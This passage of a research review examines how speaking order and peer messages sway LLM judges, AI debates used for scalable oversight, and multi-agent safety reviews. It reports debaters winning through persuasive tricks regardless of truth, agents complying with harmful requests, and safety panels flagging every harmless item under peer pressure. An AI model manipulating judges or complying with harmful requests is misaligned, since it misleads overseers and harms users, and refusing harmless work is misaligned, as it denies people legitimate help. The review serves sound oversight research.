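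### Balanced judges and lopsided ones

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, tested 15 models on 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Each model read the original post and two replies, only one of which had earned a delta, and rated how persuasive each reply was. The higher-rated reply counted as the model's choice. The replies appeared in random order, with the successful one first in 100 discussions and second in the other 100.

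Twelve of the 15 models chose the first reply between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, chose the second reply 60% to 65.5% of the time. With 200 discussions, an unbiased model would often land three or four points away from 50%, so most of the 12 results are consistent with no bias. But a model with a true rate of 58% would favor the first reply over the second by 16 percentage points, which isn't trivial.

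These October 2026 figures measure only net bias, so they are less reassuring than they look beside the legal ones. Each model saw each pair once, so we don't know how many choices would have flipped if the order had been reversed. A model whose choice flips must be wrong in one of the two orders, so the flip rate can be at most about twice the error rate. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-397B, was among the 12 balanced ones and was wrong 24% of the time, so its flip rate could be anything up to 48%.

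*BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second both times on 794 of these and the one shown first both times on only one, while the other 113 followed no clear pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 order-dependent answers, 68 favouring the second summary and 38 the first. Haiku also favoured the second option in the legal study, so this preference may be fairly general. DeepSeek 3.1 favoured the first party in that study, so models in the same family don't necessarily share a bias.

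The way researchers read verdicts can also make an accurate judge look more position-biased than it is. A common shortcut is to ignore the judge's written answer and check only whether "A" or "B" has the higher probability as the first token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that this shortcut overstated position bias in every condition tested. Three Qwen3 judges began their answers with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and on those pairs the shortcut picked whichever response came first. It changed the measured bias by 42 points, but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

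Average accuracy can also hide a position bias. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), model judges read each simultaneous debate twice, once with the argument for the correct statement first and once with it second. The open-source judges favoured whichever argument came first, so the order determined whether reading the debate raised or lowered their accuracy. On average their accuracy fell, mainly because of the debates in which the correct side came second.

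### The advantage of the last word

In sequential debates, speaking order may also affect the verdict because the side that speaks last can answer its opponent's final argument without facing a reply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* gives this as a reason to expect the second debater to have an advantage, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found a significant bias towards the second debater in sequential debates on subjective questions.

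In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) found a similar preference in GPT-3.5 when it judged debates between people on debate.org. They selected about 1,300 debates in which the closing side had won the audience vote exactly half the time. GPT-3.5 picked the closing side in 63% to 67% of its verdicts, depending on the labels for the two sides. It also favoured whichever side was listed second in the question at the end of the prompt, an effect separate from speaking order. The closing effect comes from comparing different debates, not from a swap or a rerun, so some closers may have written better final speeches than the audience gave them credit for.

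A theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), treats the last-mover advantage as a warning sign. In its model, the debaters propose numerical answers and then take turns revealing facts to a judge. Suppose both sides play as well as possible, and the judge settles on 0.4 when the debater arguing for a low number goes last and on 0.7 when the debater arguing for a high number does. The gap, δ, is 0.3. If the true answer is 0.55, the judge is off by 0.15 in both orders. For any other true answer, the judge is off by more than that in at least one order. An order effect of size δ therefore guarantees an error of at least δ/2 in at least one order. The paper concludes that a debate is probably far from promoting truth if reversing the order makes a large difference. A small difference doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the judge can reach the same wrong answer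 in both orders.

*Debate-to-Detect* (2025), by Han, Zheng and Tang, reports a small order effect in debates about whether a news item is real or fake. Teams of GPT-4o agents argue each side through opening statements, rebuttals, free debate and closing statements. One judge agent writes a neutral summary. Five others then score the two sides on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics, each dividing seven points between the sides. The total is 35, an odd number, so the sides cannot tie.

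Han and colleagues reversed which side opened in debates on 100 fake and 100 real items. The verdict changed for seven fake items and five real ones, or 6% overall. Scores moved by five points or less in 195 of the 200 debates and by between five and ten points in the other five. All 12 changed verdicts involved shifts of five points or less, so these decisions were already close.

Even the 6% may have little to do with order. When Han and colleagues kept the original order but replaced the labels "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic", nine verdicts changed. The debaters' responses were fairly random, so running the debates again without any changes might have changed about as many. The low figure is still good evidence that the opening side had no large advantage in this system. Dividing the verdict among five judges and giving both sides several turns may have limited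 any advantage, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

### Human judges and the first speaker

People who judge AI debates can also be sensitive to order, and the largest recent result favours the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns describing the scene, then making their accusations, then rebutting each other. Each of 369 participants then judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

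| Debates | True side spoke first | True side spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| All 369 participants | 63% correct | 41% correct |
| The 72 who read an unmanipulated debate | 75% correct | 32% correct |

Overall, the true side gained about 21 points from speaking first (95% interval 12 to 31). In the unmanipulated debates, it gained about 42 points (22 to 63). Both differences are statistically significant, but the order was fixed within each of the four mystery stories, so part of each difference could come from some stories being harder than others.

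If the effect is real, it goes against the argument about the last word, because the second side always gave the final rebuttal. One possible reason is that the first side also described the scene to participants who had not read the story, giving them their first account of what happened. The effect may be weaker in an ordinary debate, where the judge already knows the facts.

The experiment mainly tested persuasive tricks. In most debates, one side organised its case around facts from its opening, used a logical fallacy, added professional-sounding jargon or argued at unnecessary length. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. None of the four had a significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and none the other way,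 so the figure doesn't measure the effect of typical jargon or padding.

The 8.6-point effect of tricks and the 21-point effect of order are not directly comparable, because the former compares a side that uses a trick with a neutral starting point, while the latter compares speaking first with speaking second. Moving a trick from one side to the other changed verdicts by about 17 points, which is close to the effect of order. Participants chose the side with the trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, so using a trick roughly offset the disadvantage of speaking second.

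Participants were poor at noticing the tricks. They reported bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the unmanipulated ones. Only 30% of participants in manipulated debates correctly named the side that used a trick. This group chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

### Debate as a way of supervising models

Order effects matter for AI safety because debate may help people supervise models that know more than they do. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers and a human pick the winner. The verdicts can then be used to train the models. This depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, so that models learn to win by arguing for the correct answer.

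Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The model judges' results used both presentation orders, so a preference for one position can't explain their gain.

If one side always spoke first, some of its reward would come from its position, and training would reinforce whatever that side happened to say. Giving each side each position equally often removes this advantage on average, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. In the worked example, suppose the judge is correct in 60 of the 70 debates with a stable winner. If it reads each debate once, in random order, it will also be right by chance in about half of the 30 unstable ones, for an accuracy of 75%. If it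 reads every debate in both orders and gives no verdict when the two readings disagree, it will be right in 60 of 70 verdicts, or 86%, but the other 30 debates will produce no training signal.

A judge's confidence isn't a reliable way to find the unstable verdicts either. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4 Turbo to be unsure whenever swapping the debaters changed its decision. Instead, they counted 25% of cases in which it reversed itself and remained more than 98% confident. (The wording leaves unclear whether this is a share of all debates or only of the reversed ones.)

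Still, order is the easier problem because the people who run the debate control it. They can balance speaking positions without knowing which side is right, but they can't do the same for persuasive tricks because the debaters choose their own words. A trick that moves verdicts by 8.6 points helps a debater in either speaking position, and training on those verdicts would reward the model for using it. Telling both debaters to use the same trick wouldn't solve this, since the one who uses it better could still beat the more truthful one.

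Randomizing the speaking order only partly removes the advantage of speaking last. Each side is equally likely to get the last word, but whichever does can still make bold claims that its opponent has no chance to answer. Simultaneous debate doesn't fully solve this either, because neither side can reply to what the other says in the final round.

It is less clear how much tricks would damage supervision in practice. Khan and colleagues selected arguments for their persuasiveness, and judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because this helped the side with the correct answer more. But their debaters could support claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story. In the detective debates, the instructions gave one side a trick, which helped that side whether its answer was true or false. Persuasive skill may favour the truth only when a judge has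 some way to check the debaters' claims, and reordering their speeches does not provide one.

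## Order effects on harmful compliance

*Harmful compliance* means carrying out a request that the model should refuse. Early answers sway later ones on exam questions and moral dilemmas, so an early refusal or agreement to help might also sway later responses to a harmful request. Hardly any experiments have tested this. Studies of compliance have varied who makes the request, what comes before it and what the agent's peers claim, but they have almost always kept the speaking order fixed.

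### The missing test

A direct test of order effects would have an agent that usually refuses harmful requests, or one that usually complies, speak first in some conversations and last in others. If nothing else changed, the difference in how often the group complied would be the effect of speaking order. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have done this.

Xu and colleagues moved an agent that was strong at exam questions between first and last place, and measured influence and accuracy. No agent had any reason to refuse these questions, so the 21-point gain in influence they found may not carry over to harmful compliance. Other agents can outvote a first speaker's wrong answer, but their objections don't remove harmful instructions from the transcript. A permissive agent might therefore do more harm speaking first than last, even if it persuades no other agent, because it hasn't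 yet read any refusals.

The closest 2026 result on a safety-related outcome concerns privacy. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings for the people they represented, with each agent seeing only its own person's calendar. They measured leakage by how far the other agents' beliefs about that calendar moved towards the truth. Agents that spoke first leaked about 25% more than the others (4.71 against 3.78). This difference may be specific to scheduling, because the first speaker probably has to propose some times, which reveals something about the calendar. Leaking private information is also a different failure from complying with a harmful request.

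In an older study, *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) did vary when a harmful agent spoke. They put one misinformed agent in a group chat with four ordinary ones, had it speak first, last or in a random order, and measured how often the ordinary agents ended up giving the false fact themselves.

| Position of the misinformed agent | Vicuna 7B | Gemma 7B | LLaMA 3 8B |
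|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.3% | 50.9% | 38.4% |
| Last | 31.2% | 21.9% | 49.5% |
| Random | 48.7% | 55.6% | 56.6% |

Speaking first increased the spread of the false fact by 11 percentage points in Vicuna and 29 in Gemma, and reduced it by 11 in LLaMA 3. Ju and colleagues attribute the advantage to the opening message setting the context for the discussion, but they don't discuss why speaking first had the opposite effect in LLaMA 3.

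The false claim spread most under the random order in all three models, which is even more surprising, because a mixture of positions should fall somewhere between the best and the worst. If the misinformed agent was equally likely to take each of the five places and then kept it, the spread from the three middle places would have to average 57% for Vicuna, 68% for Gemma and 65% for LLaMA 3, well above the figures for the first and last places. If the program instead drew a new order every turn, the agent would sometimes have spoken last in one turn and first in the next, making its claims back to back. Ju and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable order makes the false claim harder to recognise and counter, but they did not test this.

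These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the ordinary agents had nothing to refuse. The study also tested a separate set of offensive falsehoods, which spread less than the neutral ones, but Ju and colleagues varied speaking order only for the neutral ones. The result suggests that order could affect harmful compliance and that the direction of the effect could depend on the model.

### A requester who always opens

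Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, measured harmful compliance between two agents of unequal rank, using 14 pairs of roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. One agent made an unsafe request that the other should have refused. The higher-ranking agent made the request in one condition and the lower-ranking agent did in the other. GPT-5 judged whether the responding agent had complied, counting partial help as compliance.

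Across six models, the responder complied in 5.2% to 8.1% of conversations when the requester had the lower rank and in 7.4% to 11.5% when the requester had the higher rank. Vijjini and colleagues also scored the conversations at turns 5, 10 and 15. The table gives the compliance rates at turns 5 and 15.

| Model | Lower-ranking requester, turn 5 → 15 | Higher-ranking requester, turn 5 → 15 |
|---|---|---|
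| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% → 6.5% | 9.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% → 7.7% | 11.5% → 10.9% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% → 5.5% | 7.9% → 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3% → 6.0% | 9.4% → 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% → 5.0% | 7.6% → 7.1% |

Compliance fell in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The judge agreed with human annotators in roughly four out of five sampled conversations, which makes such small changes hard to trust. The paper also reports 8.1% and 11.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B in the main results but 5.5% and 7.3% in a comparison of model sizes, a discrepancy several times larger than any change between turns.

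Vijjini and colleagues made the request at the start of every conversation and varied only when they measured the result. The turn-by-turn scores therefore don't compare asking early with asking late. A score at turn 15 shows whether the responder was still complying with the earlier request, but not how it would have treated the same request if it had first come up at turn 15.

These conversations also don't measure the effect of speaking first. That effect is the compliance rate when the requester speaks first minus the rate when it speaks second, and here the requester always speaks first. In one condition the principal opens with a harmful request and the teacher answers, and in the other their roles are reversed. Because the requester opens in both conditions, speaking first can't explain the difference in compliance between them. The difference could come from the requester's high rank,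 the responder's low rank, or both. The paper's results tables are easy to misread as a finding about speaking first because they label the conditions by the rank of the agent that initiates the discussion.

A better experiment with two agents would also have trouble separating the effect of speaking order from the effect of what is said. A request has to come before its answer, so the responder can speak first only by saying something else before the request. That added message can have a large effect of its own.

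### Ordinary work before a harmful request

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested an agent whose user asked for routine tasks, such as checking a balance, and then for something harmful. The agent worked in 16 simulated settings, including a bank account, an email inbox and a hospital records system, and could take actions such as transferring money or forwarding messages. They tested each of 400 harmful requests after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 routine tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent did, or set out to do, anything harmful.

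All seven models were 9 to 52 percentage points safer after 20 tasks than at the start of a session. Sun and colleagues call this the cold-start safety gap. The table shows rates of harmful compliance, calculated as 100% minus their safety rates.

| Model | No earlier tasks | After 1 | After 5 | After 20 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3% | 61.2% | 44.9% | 42.2% | 55% |
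| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 53.8% | 46.8% | 38.1% | 50% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.9% | 54.4% | 42.4% | 27.5% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46.9% | 39.8% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 30% |
| Qwen3 30B | 40.9% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 20.9% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.2% | 32.3% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17.1% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 52% |

Twenty routine tasks cut harmful compliance roughly in half in five of the seven models. The relative reductions were similar for the weakest and safest models, but in percentage points the weakest model's rate fell nearly six times as much. Most of the improvement came in the first five tasks. The average rate fell from 53% to 42% after one task, to 33% after five, and to 28% after 20.

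The effect also appeared on two existing sets of harmful tasks. Completing 20 routine tasks beforehand raised the average safety rate by 23 points on AgentHarm, which contains openly harmful requests, and by 8 points on Agent Safety Bench, where many cases are borderline and a stricter judge model scored the results. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt made the agents safer at every stage, but they were still less safe before the routine tasks than after them.

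In debate terms, this is closest to an effect of agenda order. The agent answers each request as it arrives, so later tasks cannot affect the answer. Making a harmful request after five routine tasks is therefore equivalent to putting it sixth on a list of 21 tasks. Speaking order doesn't vary, because there is one agent and one user, and the user always speaks first.

The proposed cause is that routine tasks gradually bring out an "agent persona", a pattern of behaviour that includes appropriate caution and that the system prompt alone doesn't fully activate. To narrow this down, Sun and colleagues replaced the conversation history with blank turns, then added back either the routine requests or the agent's replies. Adding only the requests raised safety by 17 points on average, and adding only the replies raised it by 8. They conclude that the requests account for most of the effect.

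The results behind that average varied widely between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, 20 blank turns raised the safety rate from 24% to 57%, while 20 real tasks raised it to 62%. For Qwen3 30B, blank turns lowered the rate from 60% to 50%. If the persona explanation is to hold for Llama 3.3 70B, it has to account for why blank turns bring out the persona nearly as well as real tasks do.

Some of the edited histories also made the agents safer but less useful. When Sun and colleagues replaced the agent's real replies with short, agreeable ones, the safety rate of Llama 3.3 70B rose to 86%, but several models became much worse at ordinary work. Qwen3 30B's score on one tool-use test fell from 88% to 65%, apparently because the agent learned from the history to answer in plain text instead of using its tools, which also keeps it from misusing them. The main result doesn't have this problem, since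 real replies changed scores on the two tool-use tests by between −4 and +8 points.

Sun and colleagues also examined the models' internal states at the start of each reply. A straight line separated the runs that ended safely from those that didn't with over 90% accuracy, and more of the requests fell on the safe side after more routine tasks. But they fitted the line to the outcomes, which became safer with more tasks, so the internal states would have crossed to the safe side whatever had made the agent more likely to refuse. The persona is therefore still a hypothesis about the mechanism. The evidence for the gap itself comes from open models of at most 70 billion parameters.

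*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses become rarer, not more common, as a conversation gets longer if the user keeps pressing for something harmful. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma model that was safest in the cold-start experiment had the lowest rate of safe responses in this study. The content of earlier turns evidently matters more than their number. The position of that content can matter too. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that, in three of the four models they tested, examples of harmful compliance had more influence when they were closer to the request.

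An agent that speaks late in a group has more text in its context than the agent that spoke first. It may be more likely to refuse a harmful request if that text is ordinary work, but less likely if the text shows another agent already helping with something harmful. Moving an agent from first to last would change both the amount of text in its context and the content of that text, and the two changes could have opposite effects on whether it refuses.

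### Wrong warnings and wrong approvals

What peers say about a request could have a more direct effect. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested this with a panel of six open models acting as safety reviewers. Each model judged items from six datasets as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading a message. In one version of the message, six peers all gave the wrong verdict, and in another, all six abstained. Hu and Qu wrote the peers' responses themselves rather than using the reviewers' real votes. The panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of the six reviewers did.

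The table shows how often the reviewers and the panel flagged harmless items.

| What each reviewer had read | Average reviewer | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstaining | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers wrongly saying "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

After the wrong message, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. One was a question about the best way to gut a fish, which every reviewer had called safe when judging alone. Even among harmless items that a reviewer had rated 0 out of 10 for severity, 85.7% became "unsafe".

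The vote made things worse because a majority exaggerates whatever most of its members do. If each reviewer wrongly flags a harmless item with probability *p*, independently of the others, the panel flags it with probability

*P* = 15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

The three terms are the chances that exactly four, five and six reviewers flag the item. For *p* = 56.5% they add up to 47%, so voting helps a little. For *p* = 87.5% they add up to 97%, so voting hurts. The crossover is at about 65%. Hu and Qu repeated the calculation with each reviewer's own rate instead of the average and got 43.9% and 100%, almost exactly what they observed. The harm therefore occurred before the vote, when the message raised most reviewers' rates past the point where a majority can correct them.

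When peers disagreed with a reviewer whose verdict was "safe", it switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but a reviewer whose verdict was "unsafe" switched to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. As a result, the panel missed only slightly more harmful items when peers sent wrong messages (7.7%) than when they abstained (6.3%).

The 75.3% and 16.8% figures are not directly comparable, as Hu and Qu point out, because they come from different items and different mixtures of reviewers. Two of the six models, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B, already called nearly everything unsafe once silent peers were present, so they had almost no "safe" verdicts left to change. Together they supplied only 24 cases to the first figure but could still contribute many to the second. Among the other four, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had larger gaps than the pooled one (98 and 82 points), Qwen2.5 7B followed peers readily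 in both directions, and Qwen2.5 32B followed them in neither. The asymmetry is real for some models, but the pooled gap shouldn't be generalized to all language models.

Susceptibility also differs among commercial models. In a smaller test with about 40 harmless items per dataset, peers that gave the wrong verdict changed 78% to 95% of GPT-4o mini's "safe" verdicts to "unsafe", but only 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's. The newer GPT-5.4 mini fell in between, at 12% to 58%.

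### Do refusals and approvals pull equally?

In a sequential debate, every later agent reads the opening message, so an opening verdict resembles the shared message in this experiment. If the asymmetry carried over, a cautious agent that opened with "we shouldn't do this" would prevent more harmful compliance than a permissive agent that opened with "this is fine" would cause. An average over all openers would hide much of the opener's influence, because opening refusals and approvals push compliance in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

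This is only an inference. An opener is a single peer, and Hu and Qu found that one wrong peer raised the rate at which reviewers switched to "unsafe" by about 12 points. When all six peers were wrong, the total switch rate was 96%. An opener's influence could still build up, since a second agent that follows the first gives the third agent two matching verdicts to read. But real agents also give reasons and reply to each other, which the simulated peers did not do.

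A model may label a request unsafe when asked to judge it, yet still carry it out while completing a task. A warning that changes the label may therefore not change the behaviour.

The speaker's identity can also reverse the pattern. When a message claimed that one senior reviewer had judged a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5 7B accepted the claim 99.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 75.8% of the time, although Llama had mostly resisted six ordinary peers making the same claim. Gemma and the larger Qwen accepted it in about a third of cases, and Mistral and OLMo never did. An early approval from an agent with a senior role might therefore be at least as influential as an early refusal. Lenient verdicts can also spread without any claim of rank. In the three-way moral debates described earlier, GPT-4.1 moved the verdicts on most dilemmas towards "not to blame" when it spoke first and Claude spoke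 last.

Evidence from auditing also suggests that direction matters, at least for some models. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had agents act as senior audit associates and make an estimate, such as how much a company should set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then objected that the figure was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. Across 12 model set-ups, some agents revised only towards the more conservative estimate, while others revised in either direction. The agents gave way to the partner in charge, colleagues and a reviewer from another firm, but in most set-ups not to the client's finance chief. A hint that agreeing would help their careers made the agents less willing to revise, and they called the hint a threat to their independence.

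Caution in auditing differs somewhat from refusal, but both studies found that how far a message moves an agent depends on which way it pushes, who sent it and which model receives it. A test of speaking order that used only refusing openers, or only one model, could easily give a result that doesn't hold with other openers or models.

A strong pull towards refusal would have drawbacks too. After the wrong warnings, Hu and Qu's panel flagged every harmless item. A group that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, but it is useless, so any comparison of speaking orders also has to count refusals of harmless requests.

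### Safety scores and the surrounding set-up

Comparisons of single models with multi-agent systems offer at most indirect evidence about order. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the most thorough of these. It tested six leading models from early 2026 on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, the software around a model that controls what input it receives and when. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another used several agents, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent these to separate workers and combined their answers. The main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers.

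Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as equivalent to no change. Individual models shifted much more than these averages. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

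The drop under map-reduce seems to have little to do with agents influencing one another. When the program split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers answered an open question instead. In a separate experiment, switching between the two formats changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions. Gringras scored the formats by different methods, so this gap reflects how safety is measured and doesn't necessarily mean the models behaved more or less safely.

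Attributing a multi-agent system's lower safety score to the agents' speaking order could be the same kind of mistake. A scaffold changes the instructions, the number of model calls, the wording of the question and the information each call receives, all at once. Gringras states that the measured effects are those of each scaffold as a whole. Isolating the effect of order would require running the same agents with the same prompts in two different sequences, but these experiments compare whole scaffolds.

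For the same reason, the near-zero average for the multi-agent scaffold does not show that order is harmless. Rearranging its agents might have raised or lowered the score, and because models moved in opposite directions, even a sizeable effect could disappear in the average. The benchmarks would also miss much harmful compliance, since they cover social bias, truthfulness, flattery and over-refusal. Over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, is the opposite error.

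## Randomizing and counterbalancing order in experiments

Running the same agents in two sequences is enough to reveal an order effect. Which sequences to run, and how many, depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

### Three quantities

Let *Y*(*q*, *o*) be the result of a debate on question *q* when the agents speak in order *o*, scored for instance as 1 if the group's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An experimenter could want any of three things:

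- *The result under one order* is the average of *Y* over questions, with *o* held at the order the finished system will use. A company whose program always has a planner speak before a critic needs this number, and a fixed order is the right design for it.
- *The average over orders* suits a comparison of two models or two prompts, when no particular order has a special claim.
- *The order effect* is a difference, such as the average over orders in which agent A speaks first minus the average over orders in which A speaks last.

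Debates in a single order give only the first of these. Xu and colleagues ran each team in two mirrored orders, so their data give the other two as well. The strong agent's influence was 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last:

average = (79.84 + 58.83) ÷ 2 ≈ 69.3%

position effect = (79.84 − 58.83) ÷ 2 ≈ 10.5 points either way

A study that used only one order would have reported either 80% or 59%, and readers would probably have attributed that number to the strong model alone.

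The 69.3% figure averages only two speaking positions, first and third, because the strong agent never spoke second. If its influence when speaking second fell between the figures for those two positions, the average over all three would be between 65.8% and 72.8%.

### Choosing the orders

The simplest protection against order effects is to draw a random order for each conversation. Over many conversations, each agent will speak in each position about equally often, but a small experiment can be uneven. In 40 debates among four agents, each agent speaks first ten times on average, but counts of 7 or 13 are common. *ReVISit 2* (2025), which describes software for running online user studies, warns that random ordering may leave some cases uncovered when a study has few participants and many conditions.

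Random assignment can leave some orders used more than others, even in a fairly large sample. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people each completed four conditions in one of the 24 possible orders, assigned at random. The paper calls this full counterbalancing, but the orders can't all have occurred equally often because 232 is not a multiple of 24. If each person's order was drawn independently, some orders would typically have gone to about 5 people and others to about 15.

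Reshuffling the agents before every round creates a different protocol from keeping one order throughout. With four agents, the last speaker of one round opens the next a quarter of the time and so speaks twice in a row. Agents also rarely keep the same position for long, which weakens the effect of holding it throughout. Reshuffling makes sense if the real system will do it too. Otherwise, it is a poor way to measure how much an agent gains by opening every round.

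*Counterbalancing* uses a planned set of orders instead of random ones, so that position is not tied to any agent, side or item. The table shows how many orders each plan requires.

| Design | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | Each agent's average place; who speaks before whom |
| Latin square | 3 | 4 | 5 | Every agent holds every place once |
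| Williams design | 6 | 4 | 10 | The same, plus who speaks directly after whom |
| All orders | 6 | 24 | 120 | Everything about the sequence within a round |

A mirrored pair consists of a speaking order and its reverse. With two agents, these are the only possible orders. With three agents, the pair ABC and CBA always puts B second, and A and C never speak directly after each other within a round.

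A Latin square can have a similar flaw. The easiest one to write rotates the agents: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Each agent speaks in each position once, but B speaks directly after A in three of the four orders and never directly after C or D. If B tends to agree with the previous speaker, B's results will depend heavily on A.

Running all the orders avoids these problems but requires many more debates. With 200 questions, four agents and four rounds, all 24 orders require 4,800 debates and 76,800 messages, while four orders require 800 debates and 12,800 messages.

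### A Williams square for four agents

A Williams design, named after a 1949 paper by the statistician E. J. Williams, also balances who follows whom. This one has four agents:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Order 2 | B | D | A | C |
| Order 3 | C | A | D | B |
| Order 4 | D | C | B | A |

Every column contains each letter once, so each agent holds each place once. To check the other property, go through the direct predecessors:

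- A follows D in order 2, C in order 3 and B in order 4.
- B follows A in order 1, D in order 3 and C in order 4.
- C follows B in order 1, A in order 2 and D in order 4.
- D follows C in order 1, B in order 2 and A in order 3.

In the square, each agent directly follows each of the others exactly once. Order 4 is the reverse of order 1, and order 3 is the reverse of order 2, so each agent speaks before any given other agent in two of the four orders.

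*StochasT* (2026) uses the same square, with numbers in place of letters, to order the turns when it tests models on four-turn conversations about images. The square evenly spreads first-order carry-over effects, meaning the influence of each turn on the next. The paper says that it eliminates these effects, but they are still present and still add noise.

Several things remain unbalanced. A opens only in order 1, where B speaks second and D speaks last. If the group is most accurate in that order, the reason could be A's opening, D's closing or anything else about the sequence. Whenever C speaks third, it has read A and B but not D. This matters if, for example, A and B are copies of one model and are likely to agree.

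Adding rounds also unbalances how often each agent speaks directly after each of the others. In order 1, D speaks last in round one and A speaks first in round two. Over four rounds and all four orders, A directly follows D seven times but follows B and C only four times each.

One remedy is to change which agent gets which letter. The 24 possible orders divide into six Williams squares of this kind. An experimenter can use the four orders of one square for the first question, those of another square for the next, and so on through all six. Each question still requires only four debates, and every six questions cover each of the 24 orders once. The three imbalances described above then disappear across questions.

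### A ten-item square in practice

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, used a larger Williams square to balance the order of a list inside a prompt, because models might favour items near the top. They asked 16 models to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases and measured how much the interpretations differed. The prompt listed ten therapeutic frameworks, such as cognitive-behavioural and systemic therapy, and each model chose one or a combination.

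There are 3,628,800 ways to arrange ten items, but a Williams square needs only ten. Each model saw each case in all ten arrangements, three times each:

15 cases × 10 arrangements × 3 repeats × 16 models = 7,200 interpretations

Every model received the same arrangements for every case, so differences between models could not come from different lists. The three repeats also show how much answers to identical prompts vary by chance.

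This is a test of message placement rather than speaking order, because the models never read each other's answers. A debate version would assign agents instead of frameworks to the slots of the square, and the imbalance between rounds would then matter.

Missing data can spoil a carefully planned experiment. Vega-Barbas and colleagues were left with 7,082 interpretations after 40 went missing and they discarded 78 others as garbled or otherwise unusable. The 40 were all lost during a single stretch of the run, apparently because a provider's service was unstable. If a program runs all the debates in one order before starting the next, an outage like this can remove most of the data for one order. Mixing the orders over time avoids this.

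### Analysing the results

When each question appears in both orders, the natural unit of analysis is the difference within a question or a set of questions. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders within 40 combinations of team and benchmark. The accuracy differences averaged 2.34 points with a standard deviation of 2.94, which gives a standard error of

2.94 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.46 points

Treating the two sets of 40 accuracies as unrelated would raise the standard error to about 3.2 points, which is larger than the effect. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, and pairing removes that variation because both accuracies in each pair come from the same benchmark.

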